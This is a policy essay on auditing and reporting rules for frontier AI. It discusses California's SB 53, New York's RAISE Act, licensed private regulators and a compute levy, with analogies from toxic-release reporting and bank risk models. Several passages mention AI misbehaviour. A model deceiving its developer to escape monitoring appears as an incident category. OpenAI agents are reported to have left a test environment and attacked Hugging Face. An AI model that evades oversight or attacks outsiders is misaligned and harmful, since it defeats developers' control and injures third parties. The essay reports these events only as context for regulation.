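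The final law has no commission and does not tell the agency to write the two standards. Instead, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Industry opposition may have caused the change, although a new commission would also have cost money. The final text improved on the June draft in one way, by adding independence and payment to the criteria for choosing auditors, which had covered only what the auditors could assess.

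### Promises by the companies

Individual companies have gone further than their trade associations. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold and named the FAA as an example for AI regulation to follow. The FAA is a good example of strict testing before release, but the 737 MAX shows that its authority is useful only to the extent that it can do its own checks.

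Anthropic published proposed terms for such a law at the same time. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, evaluators would see a developer's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models and have their questions answered. In a published review, they would say whether they disagreed with the developer's conclusions and whether its redactions were justified. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish criticism freely, including of how the developer treated them. Outside testers often get far worse access now; Apollo, for example, had three days with Astra. But the developer would still choose its evaluator.

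In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing this on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators can see decisions as people make them, instead of reading about them months later. But they also spend every day among the people whose work they judge, so it matters more that someone independent of the company appoints and pays them.

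On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Company pledges and White House Accord |
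|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No duty under SB 813; AB 1405 registers auditors | No legal duty |
| Who appoints the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | No binding rule |
| Who pays? | Presumably the developer | The developer may pay, but not by result | No binding rule |
| What access is guaranteed? | The law sets requirements | None under SB 813 | None by law |
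| Who sees the report? | The public (redacted) and state officials | SB 813 requires reports only on auditors' methods and funding | No binding rule |
| Who approves auditors? | They must be qualified and independent | The state registers auditors and designates expert ones | No binding rule |
| Who is liable? | Developers face fines of up to $3 million | An audit counts as evidence in lawsuits | No legal penalty |

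Illinois and California both leave the choice of auditor to the developer, although removing that choice was a central part of the Gujarat reform. Illinois could assign each developer an auditor from California's list of designated organisations and charge the developer a fixed fee to pay for the audit. If ten developers each needed a $3 million audit every year, a fund of $30 million a year would cover the audits, and another $3 million would pay for a second team to repeat a tenth of the work.

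Developers would have fair objections to being assigned auditors at random. They know which auditors understand their systems, and a random draw might send them one that doesn't. They would also have to show trade secrets to a firm they hadn't chosen. Limiting the draw to auditors with the right expertise and security would address most of these concerns, if there are enough such auditors.

There may not be enough independent experts to audit AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 12 co-authors, concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The report's contributors show how small the pool of experts is. Since working on it, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, has moved to Anthropic, and Ball, an adviser, has moved to OpenAI.

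### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark would give outside checkers more power. In their proposal, first published in 2019, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Every company covered must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which and can switch. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors its clients and can impose fines. The government checks the results and can withdraw the licence of a private regulator that does not achieve the outcomes.

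For example, a government might want to prevent AI models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. It would require every frontier developer to have a contract, by a set date, with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find out what it can be made to do. Each red-teaming company would choose its own testing methods. An expert group would license only companies whose testing justified high confidence that a model was safe in this respect, and would keep re-examining their work.

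Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, with the licence guaranteeing the quality of the result. They expect this to attract investment and technical talent that a government agency could not. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in this market. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued for a market in AI testing companies in 2024.

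They also suggest that competition could make the system harder to corrupt. Private regulators would have a reason to expose rivals who cheat to win clients. The government would have several sources of information about the industry and might need to supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

An obvious objection is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the risk that private regulators will help clients cheat, and say that governments must monitor results and be willing to revoke licences. Such oversight failed under Gujarat's old audit system. The state could strike off dishonest audit firms but did little to check their reports, and competition among dozens of licensed firms pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work.

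The number of clients also matters, because a private regulator with 1,000 banks to serve can lose one and stay in business. If five frontier developers shared three regulators, at least one regulator would have no more than one client, and losing it would put that regulator out of business. Hadfield and Clark recognise that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators, and they hope regulators will operate in many countries. But that would add few clients in frontier AI, where the same few companies supply most of the world.

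*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should pay private regulators. In the model, each regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. AI companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Some companies always do, some never do, and others do only if the regulator is good enough to catch unsafe development.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can fail to sustain good testing. Suppose good testing costs a regulator $1 million per client, poor testing costs nothing and catches nobody, and the bounty is $3 million. If the client behaves safely whenever testing is good, a good regulator catches nobody and loses $1 million, while a poor one breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing in good testing, and the client goes back to being unsafe.

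Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With the same numbers, a good regulator receives $3 million and keeps $2 million after costs. A poor one loses its payment if the government discovers what it missed. If the government discovers a share q of these failures, the poor regulator expects to earn 3 × (1 − q) million dollars, so good testing pays better only when q is above one third. A larger payment costs more but lowers the share the government needs to discover. When AI systems pose little risk, these payments can slow companies that would have done no harm.

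The model supports paying regulators for vigilance, but it doesn't address the worry about leniency, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting each company look for the weakest one. In the model, the government also pays the regulators, while Hadfield and Clark would have companies buy the regulators' services.

A government could combine the two ideas by choosing which private regulator oversees each developer and giving more work to the regulators whose findings held up best in repeat checks. Regulators would still compete, but for the government's approval instead of the developers'. They would have less reason to cut costs, so the government would need to control fees. It would also need enough technical staff to repeat some of the tests, though Hadfield and Clark hoped the market would supply that expertise.

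## What companies must report

A government that can't repeat a developer's tests depends on what the developer reports. A reporting duty has several parts that a legislature can change separately. The trigger is the event or quantity that creates the duty, and the content is what the company must report. The other parts are the deadline, the recipient, the redactions allowed and the penalty.

If a law is changed so that companies must report stolen model weights only after someone has been hurt, officials may not hear of a theft until it is too late. California made almost exactly this change in 2025. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and a thief who copies those of a frontier model can run it and train away its safeguards. An official who hears about the theft on the first day can warn likely targets. The narrower law would still have a clause on stolen weights, a deadline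 and a fine.

### A precedent from chemical plants

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster. Industrial plants must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. The law relies on publicity rather than limits on releases, and reported releases fell steeply after reporting began.

A plant generally has to report its releases of a chemical only if it makes or processes at least 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses at least 10,000 pounds in other ways. Whether it must report therefore depends on how much it handles, not how much it releases. If a plant processes 26,000 pounds and releases 2,000 one year, then processes 24,000 and releases 1,900 the next, its reported releases drop to zero even though its actual releases fell by 5%.

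The environmental economist Lori Bennear examined this problem in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), using data from Massachusetts, where plants also report how much of each chemical they use. She estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in releases there could have come from plants dropping below the reporting threshold. Using less of a toxic chemical is often good in itself, but the published totals could mislead people even if every plant obeyed the law. A count of AI incidents could also mislead people if the number of reports fell after a legislature narrowed the definition of an incident.

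The later fight over the inventory was about how much detail companies had to report. Plants with little waste could file a short form, which named the chemical but gave no quantities. In December 2006 the EPA raised the limit for using this form from 500 pounds of waste a year to 5,000 for most chemicals, as long as no more than 2,000 pounds reached the environment. The agency said this would spare small businesses paperwork and keep detailed reports on about 99% of the total weight released.

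The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2007 that about 22,000 of nearly 90,000 detailed reports could disappear. The remaining reports could still cover most of the weight, because most of it comes from a few large plants. But people who live beside a small plant want to know about that plant, and they can't learn about it from the national total. Several states sued, and Congress restored the old limit in 2009.

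### From the July draft of SB 53 to the law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, began in early 2025 as a smaller bill with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. That summer, an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In July, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, added requirements for companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. *What They Are Saying*, published by Wiener's office, presented the amended bill as enacting the group's recommendations.

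The enacted version of SB 53 requires far more than the first version, but less than the July draft. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, compared the July draft with the law Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The table lists the main changes, with the request and the reason on record for each.

| Provision | July 2025 draft | Enacted law | Reported request | Other reason on record |
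|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered model weights | Report if it could create a safety risk | Report if it causes death or injury | Not attributed to anyone | None given |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, officers and board members | Employees who deal with the risk of critical incidents | AI companies, according to a sponsor of the bill | Protecting trade secrets |
| Outside audits | Included | Developers describe any use of outside assessors | Not attributed to anyone | None given |
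| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation | Not attributed to anyone | None given |
| Size of a catastrophe | 100 deaths | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan questioned the figure | She thought 100 was a lot of lives |

The last change made the law stricter. The $10 million fine may have been in the bill only briefly, since a California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version describes the penalty as unspecified.

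Who asked for the other changes is mostly unknown. The California Assembly (2025) recorded that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill in July, and that the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Wiener's staff told San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group.

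When reporters asked who had requested each edit, Wiener's office said it could not answer. The Senate Rules Committee later released letters sent to other committees but withheld direct communications with Wiener and his staff, as San Francisco Public Press reported in December. The exemption the committee cited allows the legislature to withhold such records but does not require it to. The amendments fit what many companies wanted, but it is impossible to tell from the public record whose request led to which edit.

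The Chamber of Commerce argued that no disclosure would be better than redactions that companies had to explain. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, still requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe and justify the redaction, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and to keep the full version for five years.

In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked the state to treat developers who followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. The final text lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard for incident reports if that standard is at least as strict. The law makes no such allowance for international frameworks, or for the duty to publish a safety framework. OpenAI said afterwards that it was pleased the law had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal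 government", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Lawmakers might also write such a clause simply to avoid duplicate reports.

### What is left of each duty

Companies must report "critical safety incidents". Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of the model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophe also counts. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

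The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because of the change to the trigger, the theft of weights doesn't qualify under the clause on weights if no one has been hurt yet, so neither deadline starts, even if an attack seems imminent.

The law doesn't define "discover" either, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out to company lawyers. A developer that monitors its models less will discover fewer incidents.

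Large frontier developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, which can have a longer interval.

The safety framework requirement was weakened less. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, SB 53 mostly required a few powerful companies to publish what most of them already shared, though inconsistently. But a company can ignore a voluntary policy without legal consequences. Under SB 53, a developer commits a violation if it breaks its own framework. It also commits one if it makes a materially false statement about following the framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

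A company can be fined up to $1 million for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow its framework. San Francisco Public Press misread this penalty when it divided the maximum by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life. The law leaves other legal duties in place, so victims could still sue over the harm itself. The fine is still small, since a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the law's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

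### Who can speak up

Reports from insiders can fill some of the gaps in what companies disclose. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had warned Wiener's team against protecting too many people, because they feared insiders would reveal proprietary information or use the protections unfairly. Gandhi accepted part of this argument. The expert group had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties, and in this industry contractors often outnumber employees.

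The bill's text also doesn't support the December article's claim that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. The employee is protected even if no one has been hurt and the belief turns out to be wrong. The article seems to apply the definition of a critical safety incident to what employees may disclose, but in this part of the law that definition only helps determine which employees are covered.

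The narrower coverage still matters when a developer has broken no rule. Suppose an engineer who trains models but has no safety role learns that a new model could help someone build a weapon. If the developer is hiding the danger in breach of SB 53, California's general whistleblower law protects the engineer's report. If the developer has broken no rule, SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer. It would protect a colleague on the safety team, but only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

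LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation. But an employee can also sue, and once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had a broader reporting requirement. Developers would have had to report an incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including the theft of a model, even if no one had been hurt. The attorney general and the state's emergency services could have read redacted passages, except those protected by federal law. Repeat offences would have carried fines of up to $30 million. The bill would also have barred companies from releasing models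 that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

San Francisco Public Press, citing City & State New York, reported that Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, joined OpenAI in lobbying Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the bill into line with California's SB 53. City & State New York had seen Hochul's draft amendment, which replaced the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from the California law.

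The bill's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, resisted and won back some of what they had lost. The enacted law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates a state office to oversee them. But it drops the ban on risky releases and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report unauthorised access to model weights when it causes harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. The December article's judgement that the sponsors had preserved the bill's stronger accountability and liability provisions looks too generous.

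Hochul gave another reason for the change, which was to create a common benchmark with California while the federal government did nothing. Her reason is plausible, because a single set of rules saves companies work, and Newsom had already signed California's law, so New York was the state that had to change its rules. But the request, the people who made it and a draft that met it are all on record, which is better evidence of influence than any available for SB 53's September amendments. Whether the change amounts to capture still depends on how much the public gains from early reports of stolen models, and it seems to gain a lot.

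### The California law in practice

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That February, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also predicted that mandatory audits could return under California's next governor.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it is unclear whether the attack met the definition of an incident. No one died, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion, so the clause on models that deceive their developers was the only one likely to apply. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that clause covers agents that leave a test environment to attack an outsider.

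In September, Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend changes so that the rule would clearly cover loss-of-control incidents like this one, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). OpenAI had already asked for part of this in August, when it said the law should require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. Required monitoring would help with developers that don't look for incidents.

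The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, published in November 2026, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government officials are expected to verify what they say. The report calls the law a critical first step, but concludes that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The officials who carry out the law also have important choices to make, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and which incident reports deserve attention first.

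John Bailey takes a compatible view in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason to let developers choose their safety methods, but a weaker reason to wait until someone is injured before requiring a report, since theft of model weights is easy to define and the definition won't quickly become outdated.

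On 18 November, Newsom's experts recommended going further by expanding incident reporting, having the state set baseline standards, and requiring outside verification during training and after release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would have to adopt these recommendations. Outsiders can't yet count the incidents reported under the current law, because the state's first annual summary is not due until January 2027.

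### The abandoned federal rule

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have turned the reporting requirement in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order into a regular duty. Every quarter, developers would have reported on training runs above the order's compute threshold, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The information would have gone to the government in confidence.

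The rule never took effect. The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*, relaying an investigation by The Lever, says OpenAI and AI investors objected to the rule. It also describes donations made in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting Trump.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | The Biden administration proposes the rule |
| November 2024 | Trump wins the election |
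| January 2025 | Tools for Humanity, a company linked to OpenAI's Sam Altman, gives $5 million; nine days later, Trump ends Biden's AI policies |
| February 2025 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each give $500,000 |
| March 2025 | Andreessen and Horowitz give another $5 million |
| June 2025 | Elon Musk gives $5 million |
| September 2025 | Greg Brockman and his wife give $25 million between them |
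| December 2025 | The administration formally withdraws the rule |

This sequence doesn't show that the donations ended the rule. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order, and the rule was unlikely to survive once Trump did so in January. Most of the money in the table came afterwards, so it can't have caused the repeal. It could have affected the withdrawal in December, though little of the rule was left by then.

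Investors had also given to Trump's campaign before the election, and some may have hoped for this result. But donors may support a candidate who already agrees with them. Evidence of a request, such as a letter or a record of a meeting about the rule, would be more useful than evidence of another donation.

Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require incident reports and independent audits, but Tam notes in *United States* that none had become law by late November 2026.

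### What companies disclose by choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of what companies publish voluntarily. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how the company built its model (including data and computing power), what the model can do and what risks it poses, and how people use it after release. Companies can submit a report, and the researchers collect public information on those that don't.

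In the 2025 edition of the index, published in December, 13 companies scored about 40 on average, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the indicators were stricter and some companies were new to the index, so the drop doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. The differences between companies are more informative, because all 13 faced the same questions. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of them and stay in business, though IBM doesn't compete at the frontier and may have less to hide.

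The index measures disclosure, so a company with an unsafe model could score well by describing it fully. It also weights a disclosure about data the same as one about dangerous capabilities. SB 53 would raise some scores only slightly. Every frontier developer must publish a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, which most would announce anyway. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 doesn't require them to disclose how much computing power they used.

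### Redactions and confidential reports

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used browser, publishing the details before it is fixed would help attackers. A full account of a biological test could show which steps a model makes easier. Competitors could copy training methods. SB 53 allows companies to redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and to comply with other laws.

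Companies can also use the same grounds to hide an embarrassing result. A reader who sees "redacted for cybersecurity" can't tell whether the missing paragraph describes an unfixed flaw or a test that the company skipped. SB 53 doesn't assign any official to check redactions, but it requires companies to keep full copies, which preserves the evidence for a later investigation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let the attorney general see unredacted plans.

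Confidential reporting to government is the obvious compromise, and California already uses it for incidents and internal risk assessments, exempting these reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, and must publish an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures. San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies that met the bill's revenue and compute tests in 2025. With so few companies, the office will often have to choose between revealing which company it is describing and publishing very little information.

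Confidential reports are useful only if the recipient understands them and can act on them. LawAI found that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Even if a developer reported a serious incident on time and in full, the state might be able to do little in response. The office's expertise may be improving, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there.

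Secrecy also excludes the people most likely to notice that a rule is badly designed. Bennear could question the decline in toxic releases because the data were public. If plants had reported only to the EPA, the agency might have claimed a large success without anyone checking the effect of the threshold.

A time limit would help with much of this. Developers could send a full report to the state within 72 hours, with a public version to follow once the flaw was fixed, or after 90 days unless an official agreed to a longer delay. A technical reviewer able to distinguish trade secrets from embarrassing facts would read the redacted passages and reject redactions that protected only the company's reputation. Some passages would stay redacted, because trade secrets can remain valuable for years.

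## Why these rules are harder to audit than a tax

An official who reads every redacted passage can tell whether a developer obeyed a reporting rule, but not whether companies shaped the rule in their favor before it became law. A compliance audit compares a company's conduct with the rule, so a developer can pass every one even if its own lobbyists removed the law's meaningful requirements. In a rule audit, auditors compare the rule with one that would have served the public better and try to determine how much of the difference industry caused.

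A tax makes both audits easier, at least in principle. It has a rate, a base (the thing taxed) and a list of exemptions, so a favour in any of them can be measured as the money somebody no longer pays. In a standard, favours are spread over definitions, tests and deadlines. The amendments to California's SB 53 affected incident reports, whistleblowers and audits, and nobody can add up those changes because they have no common unit.

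### A levy on training compute

Suppose a government charges $1 for every 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute. A developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The chips run at 40% of capacity for 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10⁷ = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer owes $400,000.

| Figure | Developer's claim | Records that would verify it | What the law must settle |
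|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | Purchase invoices, cloud rental bills, data-centre inventories | Who reports rented chips |
| Speed of each chip | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Manufacturer's specifications, training code | Which number format counts, since chips run faster at lower precision |
| Share of capacity used | 40% | Performance logs, tokens processed per second | Whether work repeated after a crash counts |
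| Running time | 10⁷ seconds | Job schedules, time stamps on saved copies of the model, cloud bills | Whether failed and experimental runs count |

The auditor can also check the total against the model's size and training data. If the model has 400 billion parameters and the developer trained it on 16.7 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb from earlier also gives about 4 × 10²⁵. Electricity use is a rougher check. If each chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt, the run uses about 27,800 megawatt-hours, and the power company has its own copy of the bill. A developer that wanted to hide a fifth of the run would have to falsify several sets of records, some of which other companies hold.

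The weakest figure is again the share of capacity used, because the evidence for it is mostly in the developer's own logs. Claiming 35% instead of 40% would save the developer $50,000, an eighth of the bill. A developer would gain less from this lie than from lying to escape a compute threshold, though the gain grows with the tax rate.

A rule audit of the levy is also fairly simple. Suppose developers persuade the legislature to exempt reinforcement learning, which accounts for a quarter of this run. The developer saves $100,000, and the treasury can add up the savings for the whole industry and publish them. The figures show how much the exemption is worth and who benefits, though they don't establish capture, since the exemption may be justified. The treasury can't calculate the savings if exempt companies don't have to report their compute, so the law should make them file a return even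 when they owe nothing.

### A duty to keep risk acceptable

Now suppose the law instead tells developers to reduce severe risk to an acceptable level. An auditor who wants to check compliance has to decide:

- which harms are severe
- who might misuse the model, and with how much skill and money
- how likely they would be to succeed if the model had no safeguards
- how far the safeguards lower that chance, including against methods nobody has tried yet
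- how much of the danger would exist anyway, because other models offer the same help
- what level of risk is acceptable, and whether the model's benefits or the cost of more safeguards affect the answer
- how much evidence is enough, and when it goes out of date

Two honest auditors can easily disagree. One estimates that, without safeguards, the model would have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a deadly attack, and that the safeguards stop 90% of attempts. That leaves a risk of 1 in 100,000. The other starts from 1 in 1,000 and estimates that the safeguards stop half of attempts, which leaves a risk of 1 in 2,000, 50 times higher. If the acceptable level is 1 in 10,000, the developer passes the first audit and fails the second, and no invoice or log would show which auditor is right.

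Auditing a rule is harder still because its text doesn't show why legislators chose the wording. They may have written "acceptable" because nobody knew the right number, because they couldn't agree on one, or because a company asked for something vague. To find out, a critic would need the drafts and the letters behind them, and the California Senate withheld much of that correspondence for SB 53.

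### What a charge on compute misses

The levy is easier to audit because it charges for compute rather than harm, and compute is easier to measure. A developer that uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model that only translates documents pays $400,000, while someone who uses 10²² FLOP to remove the safeguards from a freely available model pays $100.

The levy also gives developers no reason to make a given model safer. A company that spends $5 million protecting its weights from thieves pays the same as one that spends nothing. If the levy counts compute used for safety training, a company that does more of that training pays slightly more.

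Economists know this problem from taxes on goods associated with pollution rather than on pollution itself. Goulder and Parry explain in *Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* that a tax on electricity reduces pollution by making people use less electricity, but doesn't encourage power stations to switch to cleaner fuel or install scrubbers. They still consider such taxes attractive where pollution itself is hard to measure.

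Congress created the American Superfund programme in 1980 to clean up hazardous waste sites, with a planned fund of $1.6 billion. Taxes on petroleum and 42 chemical raw materials were to supply 87.5% of the money. Yandle (1989) objects in *Taxation, Political Action, and Superfund* that the cleanest chemical firm paid the same rate as the worst polluter. The Tobacco Institute helped fund his research, and tobacco companies had their own reasons to dislike special taxes, but his description of how the tax worked is fair.

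At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training run costs about $56 million, so the levy adds 0.7% and would hardly change anyone's plans. In *Economic Prescriptions for Environmental Problems*, Hahn (1989) found that governments used most of the pollution charges he examined mainly to raise money, and that few were high enough to affect firms' behaviour much. A levy a hundred times higher would influence developers' plans, but the five-point misstatement about chip use would then save them $5 million.

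Governments can keep a tax simple and still reward care by combining it with a direct requirement. Goulder and Parry cite Eskeland and Devarajan's finding that a petrol tax plus a required emissions-control device can closely approximate a tax on car pollution. The AI version might be a compute levy plus specific security measures. The levy would discourage unnecessary training and the security rule would address theft, but someone would again have to decide which measures to require.

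### When banks estimated their own risk

The obvious improvement is to charge companies for the risk they create, using their own estimates where the government has none. Bank regulators have tried something similar.

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Banks generally regard capital as more expensive than borrowed money, so a capital requirement works somewhat like a tax on lending. Under Basel I, the international rules of 1988, almost every company loan needed the same share of capital, however risky the borrower. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models, if supervisors approved them, to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. Banks needed less capital for loans to borrowers with lower estimates.

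Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's loan register to study the result. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 chose the new system, and these made about half of the loans. They moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, a company could therefore have loans from two banks that were estimating the same thing, when only one bank's estimate yet determined how much capital it had to hold.

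Estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they determined required capital. For a typical borrower, this reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The lower estimates were also wrong. From 2008 to 2012, the average estimated default rate for loans under the new system was 1.8%, but the actual rate was between 2.1% and 3.0%, depending on the year. The same banks' other loans had a higher average estimate, 2.6%, but defaulted slightly less often. Behn and colleagues roughly calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new system, an increase of 76%.

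The recession at the start of this period doesn't explain the gap, because it affected both groups of loans. The order in which supervisors approved the models doesn't explain it either, because they approved the better ones first, which should have made the estimates for loans under the new system more accurate. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans (8.8% on average, against 7.9%), so they seem to have known that the borrowers were risky. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same companies.

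Behn and colleagues found that the risk estimate for an existing loan didn't change significantly when the loan moved to the new system, so a supervisor looking for altered numbers might have found none. The errors were larger for loans that banks issued after the reform. This suggests that the models became less reliable once capital requirements depended on them, but Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud.

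The reform was meant to measure risk more accurately, but it also favoured large banks, since only they could afford the modelling. They increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the old rules.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in data from American regulators. They compared each bank's estimate for a syndicated loan, which several banks share, with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter. The data covered 15 very large American and foreign banks and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, while another's averaged 69% above it.

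Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of the chance that a borrower would default. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate was 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7%. The pattern was stronger for large loans and for private companies, which outsiders know less about. It also held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so it doesn't just reflect some banks being more optimistic than others.

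This evidence is weaker than the German evidence because it compares banks' estimates with one another instead of with actual defaults, and because some of the banks were still preparing to use their models to calculate capital requirements. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found large disagreements among nine big American banks, but only a few banks set their default estimates systematically high or low.

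The studies also found different patterns. In Germany, banks understated risk most for safe borrowers, while in the American data the link between understated risk and low capital was strongest for risky ones. Each paper attributes its result to the shape of the formula that turns risk estimates into capital requirements. Both can be right, because the German study measured proportional differences and the American one measured percentage points, but an explanation that fits either pattern isn't strong evidence on its own.

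An AI law that charged developers according to their own estimates of catastrophic risk would be much harder to check. Researchers caught the German banks by comparing their estimates with actual defaults among thousands of borrowers and with other banks' ratings of the same companies. AI catastrophes are too rare to test estimates against outcomes, but regulators could have several testers separately estimate the risk of the same model. They could also check whether a developer that reports a low risk of theft is paying for security that only makes sense if the risk is high, much as researchers compared the banks' estimates with interest rates.

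### When measuring costs too much

A price instrument requires a measurement for every company it covers, and sometimes measuring costs more than the instrument saves. Grossman and Cole (1999), in *When is Command-and-Control Efficient?*, use hypothetical cases to show when a direct rule is cheaper. If a government orders every factory to install a scrubber, an inspector only has to check that it is there and working. To run a system of tradable permits, the government has to measure each factory's current emissions, decide how much to allow in total, divide that among the factories and keep measuring. They think a direct rule was the cheaper choice for the United States in 1970, when it passed the Clean Air Act.

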